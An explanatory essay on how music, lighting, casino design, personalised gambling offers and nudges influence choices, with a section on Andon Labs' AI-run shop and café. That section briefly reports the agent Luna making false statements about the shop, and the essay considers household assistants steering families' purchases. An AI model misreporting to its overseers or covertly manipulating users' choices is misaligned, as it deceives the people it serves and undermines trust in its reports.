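*The influence of in-store music on wine selections* (North, Hargreaves and McKendrick, 1999) describes a two-week experiment in which French and German music played on alternate days from a supermarket display of French and German wines. The wines were similar in price, dryness and sweetness. In *Can music influence what we buy?*, Agnew gives the results after interviewing North for a marketing podcast. He reports that 83% of wine buyers chose a French bottle on days with French accordion music, and 65% chose a German one on days with German music.

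North and colleagues explain this by association. Accordion music reminds shoppers of France, and those with no strong preference choose the French wine.

French wine's share was 35% on the German days, 48 percentage points lower than on the French days. At least 48% of buyers would therefore have bought the other country's wine if the other music had been playing. Few of them seem to have known this. The New York Times (1997) reported that only six of the 44 customers who filled in a questionnaire said the music had influenced their choice. If those 44 were typical, the music had influenced at least 21 of them.

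The 44 were about half of the buyers, so the result rests on roughly 90 people over 14 days. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) describes a repeat of the experiment with 435 visitors to a wine shop, in which the music had no significant effect. People who go to a wine shop may know more about wine or already have a bottle in mind, so the original finding could still hold for supermarkets. But one small study that found an effect and a larger one that didn't are not enough reason to expect a shift of 48 points.

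The other famous number comes from the marketing researcher Ronald Milliman, who varied the tempo of the music in a supermarket in 1982. Slow music made shoppers walk more slowly, so they spent longer in front of the shelves. Gambero Rosso's *Classical Music encourages us to choose more expensive wines* puts the difference in spending between slower and faster shoppers at about 38%. Marketers have repeated the figure for four decades, but it comes from a single study. It is hard to believe as a general rule, because supermarkets would hardly ever play anything but slow music if it reliably raised sales by more than a third.

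Areni and Kim (1993), in *The influence of background music on shopping behavior*, alternated classical music with chart hits over two months in a wine store in a large American city. Customers spent more when classical music was playing. They chose more expensive bottles but did not buy more wine, perhaps because the music suited the idea of a special purchase. An operator that earns a percentage of each sale would gain from this effect.

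A voice assistant already picks music for households that ask it to play something, so it could play French music before a question about dinner. Whether that would sell any French food is unknown.

### The street lights of Stratumseind

Stratumseind is a roughly 300-metre-long street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. Security Delta's *Stratumseind* reports 15,000 visitors every weekend and 800 security incidents a year. In a project called De-escalate, the city, its university of technology and the lighting company Philips set out to reduce aggression there with light.

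Stuff's *This party street in The Netherlands is turning nights out* describes a plan for Philips to fit the street's 25 lamp posts with connected, colour-adjustable lamps for a four-year project. One inspiration was research at a shop till, where customers reportedly behaved more politely when they paid under warm white light than under a very cool light. The city and its partners also collected data in the street with what Centric, a technology company, calls "all kinds of measuring instruments". According to Cursor's *Eindhoven De-escalate project wins national safety prize*, the light was meant to direct people's attention, create an atmosphere and make them more aware of their own behaviour. Eindhoven News' *Anti-aggression lighting tested on Stratumseind* reported at the outset that the university and Philips expected considerably fewer riots and incidents.

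Indre Kalinauskaite, then a doctoral researcher, spent several nights a week in the street during two six-month periods. According to Cursor's *Home Stretch*, observers captured the atmosphere best by answering a fixed list of subjective questions on the spot. Records of specific behaviours and visitor questionnaires had not captured it well. The observers' answers were consistent with one another and correctly predicted the hour with the most trouble, around one in the morning. When the researchers later varied the colour of the street lights, slightly warmer light went with slightly better ratings, though Kalinauskaite conceded that the evidence was not rock solid.

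One weakness is that the observers stood under the same lamps as the crowd. They could see which colour was on, and the light may have improved their own mood more than the crowd's.

Counting incidents would have avoided that problem, but incidents are too rare to reveal a small effect. Eight hundred a year is about 15 a week. If warmer light prevented one in ten of them, and incidents otherwise occurred independently, researchers would need about 97 weeks under each kind of light, or nearly four years in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. A drop of a quarter would take only about 29 weeks in total. Football matches and bad weather would make both periods longer. Antal Haans, who was responsible for the light research, explained in Cursor's *Light psychology in the wild* that real situations are often too complex for researchers to trace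 behaviour to any one thing in the surroundings.

The project's observers judged the atmosphere to be slightly better, but the project did not show that the lights reduced violence. The colour experiment also did not test a closed loop, in which sensors would detect rising tension and the lamps would respond automatically.

The project's successor, City Lab, has tried scent as well as light. CLICKNL, a Dutch network for the creative industries, reports that some of these experiments had no effect, and reasonably counts that as useful knowledge. The evidence on temperature is no better. The thermostat studies showed that people who feel cold turn up the heating, but that isn't evidence that a warm kitchen makes people more likely to choose curry.

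### A shop run by an AI agent

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models on real-world tasks, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and left Luna, an AI agent based mainly on Anthropic's Claude, in charge. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave Luna a budget of $100,000. Andon Labs told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and make a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which summarises the company's launch post, reports that Luna chose the concept, set the prices, found the stock, hired the staff and commissioned a muralist.

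According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's site, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices, staff schedules and similar matters, most without human input. Luna refers the rest to a "Board". People do the physical work. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay.

The resulting room showed little sign of expert manipulation. A New York Times reporter, in The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), found empty front windows, no sign on the façade and no price tags. Inside were two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and many candles, some of which a shopkeeper trying to draw people in would have put in the window.

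By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions staff scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. It also reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An entry in the OECD's incident database (2026), with an AI-written summary, adds that Luna made false statements about the shop and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

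In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, uses Andon Labs' post of 14 August to explain why Luna took months to act. Luna had written a staff handbook with rules on lateness, but the handbook was no longer in its memory, and it decided on the dismissal only after people at Andon Labs reminded it. On another occasion, when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended, Luna wrote "STOP". The shop was still in business in mid-August, and Luna was recommending a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment.

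An AI that works through employees controls a room only as far as they cooperate. Luna, for example, could set the opening hours but relied on employees to unlock the door.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Mona arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and, on some days, ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model can consider at one time. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs, although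 the café had no stove. The baristas eventually changed part of the room that the AI was supposed to arrange, putting its oddest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and calling it the "Hall of Shame".

Better memory would prevent many of these mistakes, and models are improving quickly. The two businesses already show that an AI can stock, price and decorate a room through other people. They provide no evidence that the room steers customers, because Andon Labs set out to learn whether an AI can run a business and did not compare one arrangement with another. Andon Market's website invites people to slow down, look around and "stay for something you didn't know you needed", but shops used similar language long before AI. The website also advertises the shop's appearance on the front page of The New York Times. Many visitors presumably come to see the AI, so even healthy sales would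 be weak evidence that the room influences what people buy.

Luna could copy North and colleagues by having the staff move the candles to the door on alternate days and then comparing the takings. It already orders the stock, sets the prices and instructs the staff, so it would need no new powers to run the test.

### Small effects, many homes

A single shop or family would learn very little from such tests. Suppose dimmer lighting makes families order delivery on 22% of evenings instead of 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter needs about 6,500 evenings with each kind of lighting, or 13,000 altogether. That is more than 35 years of dinners for one family, but a company that controls the lights in 13,000 homes could collect the data in one evening. It would learn only the average effect, and it would need to run the test for a few weeks in case one evening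 was unusual. An operator could therefore find and use effects too small for academic researchers to confirm in one street or one wine shop.

These effects may not last. The wine experiments ran for two weeks and two months, and many of the customers probably passed the display only once or twice, whereas a family lives with its lights and speakers every day. The suggestions in the HeartSteps trial lost most of their effect within weeks, and a playlist may also lose its effect once everyone has stopped paying attention to it. Hollands and colleagues call for longer studies in real settings because few existing studies can show whether people adapt.

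People can also rearrange their own homes. If an assistant dims the lamps, anyone who dislikes it can switch on another one. If somebody moves the biscuit tin from the table to the top shelf, the assistant can't move it back without a robot.

An assistant has more power over availability. If it orders the groceries, it can add three packets of biscuits a week instead of one, and they will be in the cupboard all day, whatever the lighting. Hollands and colleagues also found their largest effect for availability, though in only 154 people. The family could undo this too, but only if someone noticed, as with the more expensive washing powder. Customers in a shop or gamblers in a casino can't change the stock or the lamps, and if they dislike the room they can only leave.

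## The casino floor: surroundings, offers and data under one operator

A casino operator decides how high the ceilings are, which machines stand where, what music plays, and who gets a free meal and when. If players use a loyalty card, the operator also records how they respond. No other familiar business combines so many of the powers that a household assistant could have, so the casino is the closest precedent for joint control of options and surroundings. It is a poor precedent for defaults, though, because a slot machine normally runs only when somebody presses the button, so a player who does nothing stops gambling.

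### Mazes and playgrounds

Casino designers have two opposing theories of how the room should look. Bill Friedman, a former casino manager, published 13 principles in 2000 that all direct attention to the machines. Finlay-Gough explains in *The Influence of Casino Architecture and Structure on Problem Gambling Behaviour* that Friedman wanted low ceilings, no signs above the machines that might draw the eye upwards, and short, maze-like paths between small gambling areas. The consultant David Kranes had argued in 1995 for what researchers now call the playground design, which has high ceilings, plenty of space, a layout visitors can easily understand, and natural elements such as plants, water and a painted sky.

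In *Understanding Gaming Floor Influences on Player Behaviour*, Griffiths reports that Friedman found more players in real casinos with short lines of sight, mazes and tightly packed machines than in spacious ones. But casinos differ in many other ways, and Friedman considered location even more important than design. A casino in a good location may have packed in more machines because it already had more players.

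Karen Finlay-Gough, Harvey Marmurek and colleagues in Canada compared the playground and machine-centred designs in experiments. In one that Griffiths describes, they showed 101 gamblers video simulations of both designs, with either ordinary casino noise or music, and asked how likely they would be to gamble more than they had planned. Music raised that likelihood in the playground design and lowered it in the machine-centred one. An operator who found that music encouraged gambling in a playground casino might therefore get the opposite result by playing the same music in a machine-centred one.

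In a later experiment, 275 slot machine players each watched ten one-minute videos and rated how much they would gamble in each place, from 1 (about as much as they had intended) to 7 (much more). The playground design averaged 3.35 and the machine-centred design 2.98, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Bright colours also raised the ratings, but flashing lights, crowding and symmetry made no significant difference. Finlay-Gough considers the result consistent with the group's earlier work, but Griffiths reports that the group's 2006 experiment found lower intentions to gamble in the playground design, so the two accounts of that experiment conflict.

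Finlay-Gough also seated 445 people inside a 360-degree video of a casino. The 18 versions differed in casino design, entrance style, and the images at the edge of the viewer's vision, such as calming scenes. In the machine-centred design, neither the entrance nor the images changed how much people expected to gamble. In the playground design, they changed it in a complicated pattern that differed between men and women. Each average in that pattern comes from only about 12 people, so much of the pattern may be due to chance.

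In all of these experiments, the researchers measured what people said they would do, and nobody staked any money. What people say about their gambling can differ from how they gamble. Griffiths describes a study by Ladouceur and colleagues (2005), who placed slot machines in private cubicles, against a wall or on a counter. Players' reports suggested that the cubicles encouraged them to lose control, but their actual gambling did not support this.

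### Music, light and scent during play

Other researchers have recorded what people do while they gamble, though usually in a laboratory and for small sums. Griffiths and two colleagues had 60 people play ten games of virtual roulette with fast music, slow music or none. People bet faster with fast music but did not bet more money.

Mentzoni, Laberg and colleagues (2014), in *Type of musical soundtrack affects behavior in gambling*, gave 101 Norwegian students 50 kroner (about $9) to play a card game at 3 kroner a bet. They could stop at any time and keep any winnings. The software fixed the results in advance, so anyone who kept going ran out of money after 86 bets. Students who heard slow jazz placed 77 bets on average, while those who heard fast pop placed 67. The fast-music group chose their cards more quickly, in 0.52 seconds compared with 0.72 for the slow-music group.

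The slow music would have been worth more to an operator because it added ten bets. Saving a fifth of a second on each of 67 bets frees about 13 seconds, enough for only a few more. The true effect of the slow music may be larger, since that group was close to the limit of 86. Both groups enjoyed the game equally, so asking players whether they liked it would not have revealed the effect.

The evidence on light and scent is older and thinner. In a 1982 experiment by Stark and colleagues, red light inhibited gambling less than blue light did. Hirsch (1995) tested scent in a Las Vegas casino, in one of the few studies of real-money gambling on a casino floor. For one weekend, Hirsch scented two areas of slot machines, each with a different scent, and left a third unscented. Griffiths reports that players gambled significantly more around one of the scents than on the weekend before or after.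 Gambling did not change significantly around the other scent or in the unscented area. Because only one of the two scents had an effect and the test lasted a single weekend, the result could easily be due to chance.

### Losses that sound like wins

A modern slot machine lets people bet on several lines at once. Suppose a player bets 10 cents on each of nine lines, and one line pays 40 cents. The player has lost 50 cents, but the machine plays a jingle and animates the matching symbols, much as it would for a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

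*The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 96 gamblers, most of them recruited at the entrance to a slots venue in Ontario. Each played 200 spins on a simulator with sound and 200 without. Both sessions contained 28 real wins, 28 disguised losses (payouts smaller than the bet, presented as wins) and 144 ordinary losses, so the simulator signalled a win twice as often as the player won. When asked how many times they had won more than they bet, players guessed 33 on average for the silent session and 36 for the session with sound. Nearly three quarters of those who stated a preference chose sound.

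Sound accompanied the real wins too, so this experiment can't show that the jingles worked by disguising losses. *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) summarises a later experiment that came closer to showing this. Silencing only the disguised losses barely changed players' estimates of how often they had won, perhaps because the animations still misled them. Playing a "raspberry" noise after every loss, disguised or not, lowered the estimates significantly.

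Scarfe and colleagues then looked at how long players paused before pressing the button again. Players usually pause longer after a win than after a loss. When a negative sound followed the disguised losses, players paused more briefly, as they do after ordinary losses. This suggests that they had recognised the outcome as a loss, though the first group tested were students who all left with the same $10.

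Many players bet the smallest amount on the largest number of lines. This does not change the share of money the machine pays back, but it produces more disguised losses. A machine that offers dozens of lines therefore makes it easy for players to choose a game that feels more generous than it is. In another experiment that Scarfe and colleagues cite, high-risk gamblers kept playing longest when the machine produced a moderate number of disguised losses.

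### Harrah's experiments on its customers

The machines played the same jingles for everybody, but Harrah's Entertainment, an American casino chain, wanted to know what would work on each customer. *Lucky Numbers* (Binkley, 2000), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the company ran thousands of trials over two years to find out what gets people to gamble more.

In 1997 Harrah's launched a card that players inserted into slot machines or handed to supervisors. The card recorded their favourite games and how fast they played, and it let them earn free drinks, rooms and show tickets. At first the company gained little from the data, because managers at individual casinos were unwilling to share it with one another and executives did not know how to use it. Harrah's owned the rooms, machines and records but did not yet run them together. It then hired Gary Loveman, a Harvard business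 professor, as chief operating officer with authority over every property. An AI that already ran a home's lights and shopping would not need to persuade separate managers to cooperate.

Loveman's team sorted 16 million gamblers by characteristics such as age, likely losses and frequency of play, and tested offers on them. In one trial, they gave a group of frequent slot players from Jackson, Mississippi, a typical package worth $125: a free room, two steak meals and $30 in chips. A similar group got $60 in chips and gambled far more. Profit from the revised promotion nearly doubled, to $60 per person per trip.

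The rise in profit was about $30 a trip, while the face value of the offer fell by $65. The saving alone could therefore explain the extra profit, although an otherwise empty hotel room costs a casino much less than its listed price. Binkley doesn't say how much more the second group gambled.

In another trial, Harrah's picked monthly visitors who lived nearby and hit the slot machine buttons quickly. It sent them cash and food offers that expired in consecutive two-week periods, so a player had to come twice to use both. The group's average rose from 1.1 to 1.4 trips a month. Binkley mentions no control group, so the players might have made some of the extra trips anyway.

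The head of the Las Vegas casino credited Loveman's team with raising the response to mailed offers from 3% to 8%. That is a large improvement for a marketing department, but 92% of recipients still ignored the offer. All of these figures came from the company, whose share price was rising on news of its marketing results.

Harrah's also watched for customers who gambled less than usual, for example by skipping a monthly visit. The company "intervened" with a letter or phone call offering a free meal, a show ticket or cash. In Binkley's account, the trigger was the fall in gambling, not a run of losses. Staff on the phone encouraged customers to talk about earlier visits and listened for phrases such as "steak dinner" to work out what to offer. This was a closed loop, although people carried out some of the steps.

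One trial tested a common belief in the industry that gamblers notice when a slot machine's odds get slightly worse. Loveman suspected that they don't, in which case casinos could lower the odds a little and keep the difference.

### Personalised offers in 2025 and 2026

Online gambling companies have automated much of what Harrah's did by letter and phone. *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), by Australia's online gambling regulator, ACMA, reports that Sportsbet has close to half of the country's online betting market and feeds real-time data into software that decides which content and odds each customer sees. iGB's *Coolbet chooses Golden Whale to transform player engagement* reports that another company, Coolbet, adopted a system for "automated bonus optimisation" in October 2026. *Leveraging AI to protect people who gamble*, from IAGR, an association of gambling regulators, warns that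 AI could send a limited-time promotion to someone on a losing streak, but names no company that does this.

It is much less clear how well AI personalisation works. ACMA found that some companies were reluctant to disclose how they use AI and that some of the outside commentary was speculative. Mihai, Aleca and Iordache (2025), in *AI Personalization and Its Influence on Online Gamblers’ Behavior*, compared betting records from 2016 and 2021. Despite the title, they had no data on what any AI system did in either year, and make no causal claim. Some people in the industry are sceptical. Fraser Dunk of the company Jurnii, interviewed by Tupikova (2026) in *Jurnii's Fraser Dunk*, thinks operators overstate the returns from personalisation and should fix the basic parts of their services first.

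There is better evidence on direct marketing as a whole. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes an observational study that linked direct messages and refund offers to more betting. But companies may send more messages to people who already bet heavily. To avoid this problem, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, recruited about 400 regular Australian bettors who were willing to stop receiving emails, texts and notifications from betting companies, and randomly assigned some of them to stop receiving these messages.

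Over two weeks, the 96 people who opted out reported placing 23% fewer bets and spending 39% less than the 131 who kept receiving the messages. They also reported 67% fewer harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting. These effects are large for a change that involves neither treatment nor a ban.

A serious weakness of the trial is that the researchers excluded another 151 people assigned to opt out, about six in ten of that group, because they never sent proof that they had done so. Those who contacted every company and sent screenshots may have been more determined to cut down, and nobody in the other group had to pass a similar test. The trial also can't show how much of the effect came from personalisation, let alone AI.

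The University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* quotes Naman Jawaid, a former gambler who remembers getting free bets after a few days without gambling. Harrah's did much the same for people who skipped a monthly visit, but a betting app can react within days and without a phone call.

Companies can use the same records to find customers with gambling problems. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, a plan for a research review, cites two models that used casino account data to predict which players would report a gambling problem. Given one player with a problem and one without, the better model would give the first a higher risk score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A researcher who has worked on such systems warns in the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection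 of problem gambling* that companies could repurpose them to find the customers who respond most to promotions.

### The machine zone

The anthropologist Natasha Schüll began studying casino design in the early 1990s. She later interviewed gamblers and industry executives in Las Vegas, where she also worked in a treatment programme for gambling addiction. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* summarises the resulting book, *Addiction by Design*. The compulsive players she met were not trying to win. One, Mollie, spent whole pay cheques on video poker in two-day binges and wanted only to stay in the "machine zone where nothing else matters". Another found winning irritating because she had to wait while the machine counted up the jackpot.

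Schüll's account helps explain why newer machines pay out many small wins instead of a few large ones, since small wins don't interrupt play. She found no designer asking how to addict people. The designers talked about increasing profits, and they arrived at machines that suited compulsive players. A learning algorithm trained to increase revenue could also arrive at such designs.

Most casino visitors, however, never develop a gambling disorder. MIT News reports that 1 to 2% of Americans have one, and Scarfe and colleagues put the rate of problem gambling in Canada at about 0.6%. Schüll interviewed people because they gambled compulsively, so their experience is weak evidence about someone who spends $40 on a night out.

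Few people have a gambling disorder, but MIT News reports estimates that they provide 30 to 60% of revenue from gambling machines, and one study that Scarfe and colleagues cite puts the figure for Ontario at about 62%. In the most cautious combination of these estimates, 2% of people provide 30% of the revenue. The average person in that 2% then spends about 21 times as much on machines as the average person in the rest of the population, a group that includes people who never gamble. A casino can truthfully say that it doesn't harm most of its visitors while depending on revenue from those it does harm. Software that learns from bets would also learn disproportionately from these players, because they place so many bets.

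### Clocks, breaks and limits

Casinos are known for having no clocks or windows, but Griffiths found little research on whether adding them would make any difference. A clock might help players keep track of time. In an experiment that Mentzoni and colleagues cite, people who heard only casino noise underestimated how long they had been playing, while people who heard music judged the time more accurately. It is unclear, though, whether someone like Mollie would look at a clock.

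Giving people information seems to achieve little. Velasco, Scattola and colleagues examined 16 reviews in *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* (2021) and found no evidence that warning signs in venues work. Information centres inside casinos corrected some mistaken beliefs about chance but did not change how visitors gambled.

Changes to the setting have worked better. Velasco and colleagues count restrictions on smoking and alcohol among the most effective measures. Smoking restrictions may help because a smoker who has to go outside takes a break from the machine. Shorter opening hours reduced harm in some studies but not in others. In one case they failed partly because clubs closed at different times and some venues were exempt, so gamblers could presumably go elsewhere. Mentzoni and colleagues cite a study of Norway's ban on slot machines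 that accept banknotes. People could still play with coins, but after the ban they played the machines less often and a smaller share had gambling problems.

Researchers disagree about slowing the machines down. Several studies that Mentzoni and colleagues cite found that at-risk gamblers play more intensively when the result comes quickly. Schüll nevertheless calls slower machines "wrongheaded", because people may just play for longer with the same money. Who is right depends on what makes a player stop. A player's average loss is

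loss = bets per hour × stake × share the machine keeps × hours played.

Suppose someone bets 90 cents a spin, 600 times an hour, on a machine that keeps 11% of the money bet. They lose about $59 an hour. Halving the machine's speed cuts the loss from $119 to $59 for a player who always leaves after two hours. A player who stays until $100 is gone still loses $100, but over nearly three and a half hours instead of an hour and three quarters. The compulsive gamblers Schüll studied mostly behaved like the second player.

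A cap on total losses would protect both, as long as the player could not raise it mid-session or carry on at another casino. Velasco and colleagues covered only measures that local authorities can introduce, so they did not assess betting limits or pop-up reminders. Some gambling companies now use AI to decide when to suggest a break or a limit. According to ACMA, Mindway AI says its tool detects at least 87% of the problem cases that human experts would identify. That figure does not measure whether people gamble less after a warning.

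### Where a home differs

People choose to enter a casino, and they know what it is for. Linda Maranees, a retired woman from Memphis whom Binkley interviewed, readily agreed that Harrah's offers were a gimmick to get her to spend more, and she went anyway. Schüll also found that her interviewees understood the odds. Knowing a casino's purpose did not protect them, but it lets a more cautious visitor bring $50 in cash and leave the bank card behind. A family has no equivalent precaution against a household assistant, because most of what the assistant does is useful and nothing marks when it starts selling.

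Gamblers can also go home, and the journey seems to matter. The slot players in Finlay-Gough's video experiment expected to gamble more at a casino 30 kilometres away than at one 90 kilometres away, and Velasco and colleagues cite some evidence that gambling does more harm close to venues. Betting apps have removed the journey, and ACMA cites a 2024 survey in which, for the first time in that study, more Australians had gambled online than in venues. People can still delete a betting app and keep the phone, whereas deleting a household assistant may also mean losing the heating schedule and the shopping list.

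Other differences make the home less worrying. A casino sells a product on which its customers lose money on average, whereas a family that orders a curry gets dinner for its money. The family can eat only one dinner a day, so the assistant can't turn a moment of weakness into 600 purchases an hour. Other people in the house may also notice a pattern and object, while Schüll's gamblers sat alone at their machines. That helps more if the person who objects has the password.

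## Whether the effects add up when one system combines them

How much a family should worry about one system controlling both the options and the surroundings depends on how strong each influence is and how the influences combine. Researchers know a fair amount about single nudges but much less about combinations. Casinos, for example, arrange the room, the offers and their timing together, but none of the casino studies compared the whole combination with each of its parts.

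### How strong nudges are on average

The best-known estimate of how much nudges change behavior comes from Mertens and colleagues, who in 2022 pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. A nudge of that strength would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to roughly 67%.

Journals favour positive results, and this publication bias tends to make the average of published results too high. Small studies give noisy estimates, and if the disappointing ones go unpublished, the small studies that do appear will report larger effects than the big ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied several statistical models of this bias to the same data and gave most weight to the models that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when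 they kept only the most precise result from each study.

The correction affected some kinds of nudge more than others. For nudges that give people information, the data were about 34 times more probable if the average effect was zero than if it wasn't. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The data for this second group, which includes most of what a household assistant could do, hardly favour either a zero or a nonzero average effect.

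Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Since 91% of the published results are positive, an average near zero would then imply a large number of unpublished negative results. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Using a method that doesn't need the assumption, Replication Index estimates the average of the positive effects at 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60. Both analyses find that effects vary widely. That variation matters more than the average to an operator that tries many nudges and keeps the ones that work.

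Reviews from the past two years mostly find small average effects. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials of interventions that included financial incentives as well as nudges. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a similar analysis by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which the average fell from 0.27 to 0.004 after a correction that they warn can go too far. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, report no remaining effect for climate measures that don't pay people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* also reports no remaining effect across 89 studies that used other people's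 behaviour or opinions to encourage healthier habits.

Another way to avoid publication bias is to count every trial an organisation runs, whether or not it worked. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) does this for 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. The average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 points in academic papers. The paper attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) also shows that the academic average drops to 6.4 points without a single paper about bananas.

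The 1.4-point figure is a poor guide to the effect of defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials that changed a default. But a typical nudge-unit trial used several techniques at once, such as a simpler letter, a reminder and a remark about what other people do, so 1.4 points is roughly their combined effect.

### The household example in log-odds

Percentages are awkward to add. Four influences worth 20 points each would take a family from a 30% chance of ordering dinner to 110%. Statisticians avoid this by adding log-odds instead. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

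log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and log-odds of −0.85. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.5, whatever the starting odds, and the resulting chance never exceeds 100%.

Suppose the family has a 30% chance of ordering the operator's dinner on an evening when the assistant doesn't steer them. The operator then uses a default, a shortlist, a well-chosen moment and the kitchen lights.

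| Influences | Total added to the log-odds | Chance of ordering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% |
| One of 0.4 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Four of 0.4 that add fully | 1.60 | 68% |
| Four, the first of 0.4 and each half as strong as the last | 0.75 | 48% |
| Four of 0.05 that add fully | 0.20 | 34% |

At 68%, the family orders about 139 more dinners a year than it would without steering. At 34%, it orders about 16 more, which it might never notice. Across ten million homes, though, that would be 160 million more dinners a year.

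*RCTs to Scale* reports an average effect of 8.7 points in academic papers, or about 0.41 on the table's scale, which is close to the single influence in the table. Its average for nudge units is 1.4 points, or about 0.09 for a whole package, which would move the family from 30% to 32%. Even the last row of the table shows a larger effect than that.

Some single influences are far stronger. In Sacramento, enrolling households in an electricity tariff automatically instead of inviting them raised participation from about 20% to over 95%, a shift of more than 4 in log-odds. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling the AI to persuade added about 1.5 in log-odds to the effect of first place in the chat. A default as strong as Sacramento's would mean curry nearly every night and the lights would hardly matter, but the family would presumably cancel far more often than those households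 left their plan, because a curry is much harder to overlook than a tariff. Nobody has measured the size of these influences or their interaction for a system with joint control, so we can't yet tell which row of the table is closest.

### How influences can reinforce or weaken each other

With two influences, the total is

total effect = first alone + second alone + interaction.

If the interaction between two influences is zero, their effects add fully. If it is negative, the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If that negative interaction is also larger in size than the second effect, the operator would have achieved more by using the first influence alone.

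Suppose a family notices the assistant's offer on half of all evenings and accepts it on 40% of those evenings, so they order on 20% of evenings overall. Adding a chime alerts them on half of the evenings when they would have missed the offer, which raises orders to 30%. A second chime of the same kind alerts them on half of the evenings when they would still have missed it, which raises orders to 35%, so it adds half as much as the first, as in the fourth row of the table.

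Now suppose the operator drops the second chime and describes the meal more temptingly, which raises acceptance from 40% to 60%. The description alone would also raise orders to 30%. Combined with the remaining chime, it raises them to 45%, a gain of 25 points from two influences that would each add 10 alone. Influences can strengthen each other when they work at different steps, but they tend to weaken each other when they serve the same purpose.

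The four kinds of control act partly on different steps of the decision. Timing affects how hungry the family is when the system asks, and the shortlist affects which options the family compares. But when the default is strong, the other three have less effect.

### Experiments with more than one nudge

A proper test of whether two nudges add up needs four groups: one gets neither nudge, one gets both, and the other two each get a different one. Such experiments are uncommon, and their results differ.

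*How employees can break out of their learning comfort zone* cites two studies in which combining interventions worked. In one, households received general reports on their energy use, reports on their use at peak times, or both, and neither kind of report weakened the other's effect. In the other, farmers became more willing to adopt a smartphone app after learning that others thought they should, or after a nudge that appealed to their concern for how others saw them. The two together had a significantly larger effect than either alone.

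*COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* reports a survey of Americans that presented a vaccine passport as already in place, as something their peers supported, or as both. On one statement, the joint effect was "218% larger" than that of the first nudge and 162% larger than that of the second. Taken literally, these figures mean the combined effect was about 44% larger than the sum of the separate effects. If they instead mean 2.18 and 1.62 times as large, a common slip, the combined effect was about 7% smaller than the sum. The survey measured only what people said about a policy, not how they behaved.

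The effects of combined nudges can also add up on a measure that doesn't matter much. In *Alleviating behavioral biases at job search*, a laboratory experiment, one nudge raised the lowest wage people would accept, and adding a second raised it further. But the two nudges together had no significant effect on how hard people searched or how much they earned.

Comparisons between separate studies are weaker evidence, because the studies differ in other ways. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pools 51 studies of attempts to get clinicians to talk to patients about the goals of their treatment. Nudges that only made the subject more noticeable had an average effect of 1.42 in log-odds, compared with 0.85 for those that added other kinds of nudge, but this difference could be due to chance. Nudges did better, however, when combined with other kinds of measures (1.39) than when used alone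 (0.64). In *Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices*, participants chose a dish promoted by a "hybrid" nudge 60% of the time, compared with 21% in the control group. The effect is very large, but it is based on only 121 choices, and a comparison with no nudge can't show how much each part of the hybrid contributed.

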